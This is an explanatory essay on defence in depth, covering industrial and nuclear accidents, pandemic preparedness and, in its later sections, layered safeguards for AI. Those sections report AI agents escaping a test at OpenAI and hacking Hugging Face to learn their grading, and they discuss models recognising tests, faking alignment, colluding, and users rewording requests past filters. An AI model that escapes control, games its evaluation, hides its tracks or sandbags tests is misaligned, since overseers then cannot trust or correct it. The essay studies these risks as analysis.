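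Another outbreak in 2026 was over within two months. In May doctors identified Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people, on the cruise ship *Hondius* in the Atlantic. Thirteen people on board caught it and three died, according to ABC News' *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine* (2026). Authorities followed about 653 potentially exposed people from 33 countries, and knew whom to look for because the ship had a passenger list. In *Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel* (2026), Naqvi, Choi and colleagues report that all 88 contacts in the United States completed 42 days of monitoring and none fell ill. This is a weaker success than Uganda's, because Andes virus usually needs close, prolonged contact to spread and the outbreak might have died out anyway.

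### What recovery did not restore

The measures against COVID-19 also did harm, some of which outlasted the emergency. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 but more than recovered the next year. Children's learning did not recover so quickly. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's progress, with larger losses among poorer children. The losses appeared early in the pandemic and had not shrunk by 2022. In Sweden, where primary schools stayed open, tests of young readers found no loss.

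An uncontrolled epidemic would also have closed schools and businesses, as staff fell ill and parents kept children at home, so these harms do not show that governments should have done nothing. They are a reason to act early, since a country that stops an outbreak at 100 cases needs restrictions for weeks instead of months. They are also a reason to weigh the harm each measure does against its effect on R. If closing schools cuts transmission by 7%, better ventilation might do as much with far less harm to children, but if the true figure is 38%, few alternatives could match it.

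### The Pandemic Agreement

Countries tried to fix some of these failures with a treaty. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. It covers prevention, surveillance and the supply of vaccines and medicines, but does not let WHO order lockdowns or vaccination.

The hardest question was what countries should get in return for sharing dangerous pathogens. A government that quickly shares samples and genetic data helps companies everywhere develop vaccines, but may then be among the last able to buy them, as many poor countries were in 2021. Under the planned system, participating companies would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests, and would donate at least half of that share.

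Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted the annex. They missed the May 2026 deadline. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) now gives May 2027 as the target, after which 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the original talks, warns in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that a long negotiation is risky because the experienced diplomats and health experts will move on. The United States, which has some of the largest vaccine manufacturers, has left WHO, so even a finished agreement would not bind it.

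## Whether safeguards are kept in working order

Emergency pumps, vaccine factories and mask stockpiles sit unused most of the time, and they can fail without anyone noticing. A backup generator may have a cracked fuel line for two years before a power cut reveals it. Such hidden failures can make a safeguard far less reliable than its designers intended.

Regular testing limits the problem. Suppose a hidden fault develops on average once in M years, and staff test the layer every T years and repair whatever they find. If T is much shorter than M, the layer is out of order for about this fraction of the time:

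T / (2M)

A layer that develops a fault once every ten years on average is out of order 0.4% of the time if staff test it monthly and 5% of the time if they test it yearly. If nobody ever tests it, it has a 63% chance of being broken after ten years. The first two figures assume that each test checks everything the layer must do in an emergency, and many tests do not.

### How layers decay

People also get used to faults they know about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found eroded rings after earlier flights, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the next eroded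 ring seem more normal. Many were also reassured by a second ring behind the first, but on the unusually cold morning of the 1986 launch, both rings in one joint failed.

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a related process, in which managers look for ways to save money and workers look for ways to save effort. Both see the savings immediately but can't easily see how much closer they have moved to an accident. Layered controls make this drift toward an accident harder to notice, because breaking one rule has no visible effect while the other layers hold. Several departments can each use up their safety margin while believing that the others still have theirs.

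In *Observability-in-Depth*, Favarò and Saleh (2014) argue that defence in depth tends to hide faults because its purpose is to keep a local fault from affecting the whole system. A physical barrier can also hide what is behind it. At the Sago coal mine in West Virginia, methane built up behind the seals of an abandoned section and exploded in 2006, killing 12 miners.

People can excuse a layer they know is weak by pointing to the other layers. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected take more risks.

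### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, about a tonne of water got into a tank holding some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The mixture heated up until a safety valve gave way and gas spread over the city. At least 3,800 people died almost immediately, and many thousands died later. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) describes the condition of the plant's safeguards.

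| Layer | State that night |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration to keep the tank cool | Staff had drained the coolant for use elsewhere in the plant |
| Scrubber to neutralise escaping gas | Off for three weeks |
| Flare to burn escaping gas | Out of action for three months |
| Emergency response in the city | No system for mass casualties, and hospitals did not know what the gas was |

The plant was short of money. Demand for its pesticide had fallen, it was running at a quarter of capacity, and the company had been trying to sell it since July. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* adds that managers had cut staff, pay and training as well as maintenance. Local officials knew about the safety problems but feared losing a large employer. Financial trouble therefore weakened the equipment, the workforce and the regulation together.

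Engineers have since doubted that the scrubber and flare could have handled such a large release even if they had been working. The loss of refrigeration probably mattered most, because cold would have slowed the reaction and given staff more time. Union Carbide claimed that a saboteur put water in the tank, but independent sources dispute this, and sabotage would not explain why the safety equipment was out of action.

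### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cracked tubes passing through the lid had leaked cooling water, and the boric acid in it had corroded the steel, probably for years. The table is based on GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) and Lochbaum (2015), in *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*.

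| Layer | State when the plant shut down |
|---|---|
| Steel lid, about six inches thick | Corroded right through in one place |
| Thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold pressure | Bulging, with signs of cracking, but still holding |
| Emergency cooling | Unsuitable paint could have come loose and blocked the water supply to the pumps |
| NRC inspections | Inspectors had seen acid deposits and clogged air filters but did not realise what they meant |

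The NRC already knew that tubes had cracked at similar plants. In August 2001 it asked owners to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a shutdown on 16 February.

The agency's inspector general concluded that the delay was due in large part to a wish to save FirstEnergy money. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this, replying that the staff experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern in waiting a few more weeks and that the agency's request had always allowed for justified delays. The cracks were also within the range that the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC had known about the hole.

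Meserve was right that the staff could not consider a hole they did not know about, but inspections are most valuable for finding problems nobody predicted. Lochbaum cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimate that the lining could have burst after as little as two more months of operation. Waiting until the end of March, as FirstEnergy wanted, would have used about six weeks of that time. The GAO also found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even this low estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted.

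Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, noticed that the NRC had used each layer to excuse a weakness in the other. It gave plants years to fix the problem of blocked emergency cooling because a large leak was unlikely. It also let them run with possibly cracked tubes because emergency cooling would make up for a leak. Either decision might have been reasonable at a plant with only one of these problems, but Davis-Besse had both.

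According to the NRC, an analysis that FirstEnergy commissioned for an insurance dispute later concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, even yearly inspections of the lid might have missed it. But an NRC inspector had been shown rust and acid on the lid in 2000, which was an earlier warning to follow up.

### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that its crew did not know were aboard. The bomber was supposed to carry only cruise missiles without warheads. Staff had changed which missiles were to be moved, but the documents that crews used each day still listed those in the earlier plan. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes the checks that should have caught the mistake.

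| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Markings to identify missiles without warheads | Placards and orange cones had given way to a sheet of paper |
| Crew opening the storage building | Did not check the missiles properly |
| Towing crew | Skipped the check |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Skipped the check |
| Aircrew | Skipped the check |
| Towing crew at Barksdale | Checked, and found the warheads |

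Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The four checks at Minot were not independent, because the crews all believed the missiles were harmless and each could assume that someone else had checked.

Procedures had also weakened over time. Crews were supposed to finish the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes, before doing anything else, but they had begun connecting the trailer during the check. The Air Force no longer required a signature and a serial-number check each time bomber weapons changed hands. Some crews did not think "verify" required them to look.

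An Air Force general told the Senate that discipline had broken down among a small group of airmen. The Defense Science Board found similar confusion among other crews and noted that reports of declining attention to nuclear work went back at least a decade. Its evidence supports the view that the problem extended beyond that small group, although the crew at Barksdale showed that people could still follow the procedure.

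### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days. The last defence was the blowout preventer, a device on the sea floor with blades for cutting the drill pipe and sealing the well. The table is based on the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014).

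| Layer | State that day |
|---|---|
| Cement to seal the well | Failed |
| Pressure tests of the seal | The crew misread them as a success |
| Control unit for the blades | A wiring error had drained its battery |
| Duplicate control unit | Also had a wiring error and a battery failure, but the two cancelled out and it probably worked |
| Cutting blades | Probably closed, but punctured the pipe without sealing it |

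Workers regularly tested the parts of the blowout preventer used in everyday drilling. Neither BP, which ran the well, nor Transocean, which owned the rig, regularly tested the emergency systems for hidden failures, and the duplicate control unit kept working only by luck.

But better maintenance alone might not have stopped the leak. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the crew's first emergency action, closing valves around the pipe, created a pressure difference that buckled the pipe. The blades could not cut the bent pipe properly. Earlier investigators had assumed the pipe bent days later. If the Board is right, one safeguard disabled the next, and a routine test with a straight pipe would not have revealed the danger.

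### What keeps layers working

At Minot, the Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed transfers with serial numbers and storing live weapons separately from harmless ones. Separate storage is the stronger measure because it still helps when a crew skips a check. The Board also wanted broader inspections. Existing ones sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft, and inspectors had missed the change in working habits. The Board's chairman, Larry Welch, told senators that the inspections no longer really demonstrated readiness, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reported. The scope of inspections can matter more than their frequency. A few years later the Board found progress but recommended fewer inspections, according to Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*.

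There is good evidence that inspections can improve everyday safety. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4% at California workplaces that the state safety agency had chosen at random to inspect, compared with similar workplaces it had not inspected. It also matters who pays the inspector. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits than auditors the factories had hired, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Neither study measured catastrophes, which are too rare for such trials.

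Incident reporting also helps, as it does in aviation, but only if someone understands the reports. At Davis-Besse, the warning signs did not reach specialists who might have recognised them.

Favarò and Saleh propose a broader principle, "observability in depth", under which operators should monitor the condition of every layer, look for latent failures before they cause trouble, and work out what could happen next. The aim is for operators to know how dangerous the plant actually is. Three Mile Island's operators, for example, needed to know how much water covered the core.

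The principle would have helped in all four cases above, but after an accident it is easy to say what people should have monitored. Favarò and Saleh illustrate their idea with past failures and do not compare plants that apply it with plants that don't. Extra instruments can also fail or mislead, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did.

### Budgets between epidemics

Safeguards can also deteriorate when governments cut their budgets. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States spent heavily on preparing for health emergencies. That spending then fell for much of the period before COVID-19.

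| Federal grants | Early level | 2020 | Fall after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local health preparedness | About $940 million (2002) | $675 million | About 50% |
| Hospital preparedness | $515 million (2004) | $276 million | About 60% |

The government handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. The stockpile had about 12 million in early 2020. After the West African Ebola epidemic, Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency funding, but by 2018 the CDC was preparing to scale back its work on outbreaks in 39 of 49 countries as the money ran out. The cycle of funding and cuts continued after COVID-19. In March 2025 the government moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic grants to health departments, saying that the pandemic was over, and states sued to keep the money.

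Spending can fall without weakening protection, because some early money bought equipment that agencies needed to buy only once. But masks expire and trained staff leave, so lasting protection needs steady funding.

Politicians have little reason to fund disaster preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters, but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

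### Rewriting the reactor rules

Supporters of looser nuclear regulation argue that some safeguards cost more than they are worth. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to completely revise its regulations. Proposals were due within nine months and final rules within 18, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order aims to increase American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The NRC must also reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and the rule that operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Makeover*.

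In March 2026, NRC officials said they would meet the 23 November deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported. By September, they had scheduled several major rules for 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Subject | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using test data from government demonstration reactors | Final in October |
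| Faster hearings on objections to a licence | Final in October |
| Narrower role for the independent reactor safety committee | Final version announced in November |
| Security at nuclear sites | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

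Supporters of the changes have a serious argument that people die from coal smoke when slow licensing keeps reactors from replacing coal plants. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close nuclear plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Some of the changes also leave safety standards alone. The new hearings will run alongside the technical review instead of after it, but applicants must meet the same requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency will take longer than its 18-month target for new reactors if safety requires it.

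NTI says that the president's nuclear orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must submit rule changes to the White House. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Nieh denies this and says the NRC still makes its own decisions. The safety committee will concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change. But a narrower review gives outside experts fewer chances to notice a problem that the staff considered routine.

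The NRC says it has adjusted its oversight to match the industry's actual safety performance. That can direct inspectors to the plants that need them most, but the NRC rated Davis-Besse's owner a "good performer" while acid was eating through the reactor's lid, and so inspected the plant less.

The accident record would be slow to show whether the new rules had gone too far. Suppose they raised the chance of core damage tenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. With about 95 reactors, the United States would still have a 62% chance of going the first ten years without such an accident. The NRC's count of near misses could give an earlier warning if inspectors still look closely enough to find them.

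## Which features of a technology decide whether layers can work

Inspectors can learn from near misses at American reactors because similar plants have run for decades at known sites. Few other dangerous technologies allow this. Layered controls need good design and upkeep whatever the technology, but they are much harder to apply to some technologies than others, and seven features explain most of the difference.

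### What each feature does

If every way of causing a disaster requires the same scarce ingredient, as every nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, defenders can guard that ingredient without predicting anyone's plan. Pathogens multiply, so a small sample can be grown into a large supply, and defenders have no scarce ingredient to guard.

The number of people able to cause harm determines how good the layers have to be. Suppose the layers stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If someone tries once a decade, an attempt succeeds on average once in 10,000 years, but if there are 1,000 attempts a year, one succeeds on average every year.

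Small leaks are dangerous when the harm can spread by itself. A reactor that releases half as much radioactive iodine does roughly half as much harm. But if cases of a disease double every five days, an outbreak that starts with one case is only about 17 days behind one that starts with ten. So containment has to be almost perfect, or later measures have to bring the reproduction number below 1.

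Those later measures take time, and often one can't start until another is finished. If officials take two days to confirm an outbreak, three to agree on a response and five to carry it out, they need ten days between the first sign and irreversible damage, whereas at Chernobyl there were only seconds.

People learn most from small failures that are common, survivable and similar to the disaster they want to prevent. Airlines have many such failures. A laboratory worker's mild infection shows something about gloves and training, but little about how a pandemic virus would spread.

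Some hazards adapt to safeguards. Thieves look for the weakest route, and natural selection favours viral variants that get past a defence. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected many vaccinated people, although vaccines still prevented most severe illness. Unlike evolution, a person can plan ahead to defeat several layers at once.

Layers may also share a weakness. Engineers can sometimes remove it, for instance by moving switchboards out of a basement. Other shared weaknesses are harder to remove. Nuclear inspections, for example, depend on the consent of the government being inspected.

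The table rates five technologies on these features. "Good" means the feature helps layers work, and "poor" means it undermines them. The ratings are rough judgements, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Feature | Reactors | Weapons material | Natural pathogens | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Good: fuel stays at known sites | Good: bombs need kilograms of it | Poor: animals carry them | Poor: DNA is for sale | Mixed: chips are scarce, but people can copy a finished model |
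| Few people able to cause harm | Good: mainly owners and crews | Good: mainly states, and thieves with inside help | Poor: anyone infected may spread them | Mixed: it takes skill, but many biologists have some | Mixed: few companies train the best models, but many people use them |
| No spread by itself | Good: fallout thins out and decays | Good: explosions do not multiply, though one could start a war | Poor: they multiply | Poor: they multiply | Mixed: software copies easily but needs computers |
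| Time to respond | Mixed: seconds to days | Mixed: perhaps weeks after a theft, none after an explosion | Mixed: weeks, if someone notices | Poor: an attacker could release it in many places | Unknown: no catastrophe to measure |
| Small failures to learn from | Good: regulators study near misses | Mixed: known thefts are few and small | Good: outbreaks happen every year | Poor: no known attack with a contagious one | Mixed: many incidents, but models change quickly |
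| No adaptation to safeguards | Good, except in war | Poor: thieves and governments look for gaps | Mixed: they evolve without a plan | Poor: a designer can aim at known defences | Poor: users look for ways past filters, and models can recognise tests |
| No shared weakness | Mixed: floods and power cuts, though engineers can separate equipment | Mixed: locks work without guards, but inspections need consent | Mixed: distrust or war can weaken every measure | Poor: one design might defeat tests, drugs and vaccines | Poor so far: cheap safety techniques fail in similar conditions |

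One good feature can make up for a poor one. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion once it has started, but bomb material is scarce, so governments can put nearly all their layers of control before that point. Engineered pathogens have the worst ratings because they can spread as a disease does and an attacker can choose the strain, the time and the place. Those ratings rest mostly on reasoning, since there is no record of such an attack.

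### Are chips like uranium?

Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no catastrophe on record either. Researchers often look to nuclear history for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so.

Several of them treat advanced computer chips as the counterpart of bomb material. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train a leading model, and only a few companies make them. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, also describe the limits of the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. A trained model is also a file of numbers, called weights, which can be copied, unlike uranium, and anyone who obtains the file can use the model without repeating the training.

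Many AI developers publish their models' weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best of these "open-weight" models 3 to 12 months behind the leading models. If that gap holds, governments may have less than a year between the first model with a dangerous ability and a comparable one that anyone can download. Controls on chips could still limit how many copies people run and who trains the next model.

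Critics of the nuclear analogy add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development and that inspectors would struggle to monitor software. There is also no shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear treaties if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

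Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear measures would not work for AI. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the wartime bomb project, and concludes that an AI developer cannot count on secrecy to keep rivals away while it does its safety work at the last moment. Another of the works models a technology race in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, an effect similar to Sagan's overcompensation.

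Hatz's review includes only works that use a nuclear case to give advice about AI, so it largely leaves out people who think the analogy is useless. It is good evidence of what researchers use the comparison for, but much weaker evidence that their advice is right.

### Preparing before the first disaster

Mengesha gives three reasons why the methods of nuclear safety and public health may not carry over easily to AI. One is that AI harms have blurred boundaries. Engineers can set a pressure limit for a reactor, and doctors can define a confirmed case of Ebola. But nobody has defined the point at which gradual psychological harm to vulnerable users becomes an emergency, so it is hard to say when a response should begin.

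Mengesha also expects AI emergencies to become more severe and to leave less time to respond, which would make learning by doing too dangerous. He adds that nuclear and health agencies built trust and common procedures over decades, often after disasters, while AI institutions would need both before the first disaster. His registry of response plans is meant to help with this.

The blurred boundaries are already a practical problem, but the shrinking response time is a forecast. Building institutions early gives people a chance to practise, but it doesn't ensure that they will act. Countries had agreed international rules for reporting outbreaks long before COVID-19, and most governments still did little in February 2020.

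### Layers around an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single safeguard reliably prevents harmful behaviour, so some risks may call for defence in depth. An AI company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter requests and answers, and monitor how people use the system. Other layers are outside the company, such as controls on the chemicals needed for a biological attack.

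Bengio and colleagues compare layered AI safeguards with using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. The comparison is fair for accidents, but it overstates how well layers protect against deliberate misuse, because a person whose request fails can reword it or split it into harmless-looking steps. They report that such attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often.

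Open-weight models have a more basic problem, because someone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. That person can therefore remove most of the layers at once. The Singapore Consensus responds to such limits by treating society's ability to withstand failures and misuse as a separate area, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control.

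Deciding how many layers are enough is also hard. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Without such a threshold, a company can keep adding filters without knowing whether it has reached an acceptable level of risk.

Some of these layers do catch people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Like the errors that sailors caught on aircraft carriers, these blocked attempts show that the safeguards have something to catch, but not what share they miss.

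### Seven techniques with similar weaknesses

Filters and monitors matter most when training has failed to make a model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven AI safety techniques against seven general failure modes to see whether the techniques would fail in the same conditions.

One failure mode is cost, since companies may not use a technique that makes their models slower, dearer or less capable. The other six are:

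- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

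The table counts how many of these six Dung and Mai mark against each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Cost | Failure modes, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | Low | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written principles | Low | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Low | 6 |
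| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Uncertain | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | Low to moderate | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a new model on the results | High | 1 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | High | 0, with 2 unclear |

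Every condition that can defeat human feedback can also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. A company that uses all three appears to have three layers, but may be little better protected than if it used one. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because only one of the six conditions can defeat both: the AI carrying the wrong lesson into new situations. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

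The exercise has serious limits, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They judged each technique by argument and did not measure how often techniques fail together. A mark means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition, so two techniques with the same mark might still fail in different models. The marks also don't show how likely each condition is.

The paper's table and text disagree in places. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both, which would raise its count of failure modes from one to three. The paper also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which differ most from training and might add the most independence. The results give good reason to doubt that several cheap training methods amount to several layers, but they cannot show how safe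 a whole system is.

### When AI checks AI

Software security offers some measurements of joint failure, which are better evidence than arguments about it. AI models now write programs, review them and attack them to find flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that these roles lose their independence when similar models fill all of them. Using another company's model as the reviewer may not help, because both companies probably trained their models on much the same public code. In one analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, at least 62% had vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

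Ghanem proposes comparing how often an AI reviewer misses flaws made by the AI programmer with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If the two rates are equal, the programmer and reviewer fail independently. In a 2025 competition, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, missing 14%. If such a system missed flaws made by a similar model three times as often, it would miss 43% of them. The competition result alone is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can check code written by similar models.

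Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether the AI systems that write, defend and attack software all fail together. Mathematical proofs and conventional testing tools can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they are not trained on the same data. The problem extends beyond ordinary software because, according to the Singapore Consensus, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests.

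### Why the risk was low in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. The company argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm undetected, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

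These arguments resemble layers, but a single weakness could undermine two of them at once. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that recognises a test could hide both its abilities and its inclinations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

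An AI model that cannot do much harm is a small hazard even if the layers around it are weak. Zaporizhzhia's long-idle reactors are safer for a similar reason, because their fuel cools further every year. AI models, however, are becoming more capable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

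Anthropic's early warnings may already be late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that risk.

### Testing and repairing software quickly

Developers can test and change AI safeguards quickly, which is a great advantage over concrete and steel. A company can attack a copy of its own system thousands of times in a day without hurting anyone, then correct a filter for every user of its online service. It can also test a filter and a monitor together thousands of times, which nobody could do with physical defenses against large tsunamis.

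Such tests cover only the attacks someone thought to try, and the results may not apply to the next model. A company also can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, are cautiously optimistic that control methods can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest in them. They discuss a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during a test at the AI company OpenAI. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods would have prevented this. They also note that the agents hid their tracks badly and that the public reacted fiercely while the harm was still fairly small.

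If later incidents follow the same pattern, AI developers will have the kind of small failures that made flying safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Quick repairs also depend on someone noticing the fault. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

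Companies can also slow the development of a hazardous technology while they improve the layers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported doing this with some of their training after the recent incidents. But she warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests.
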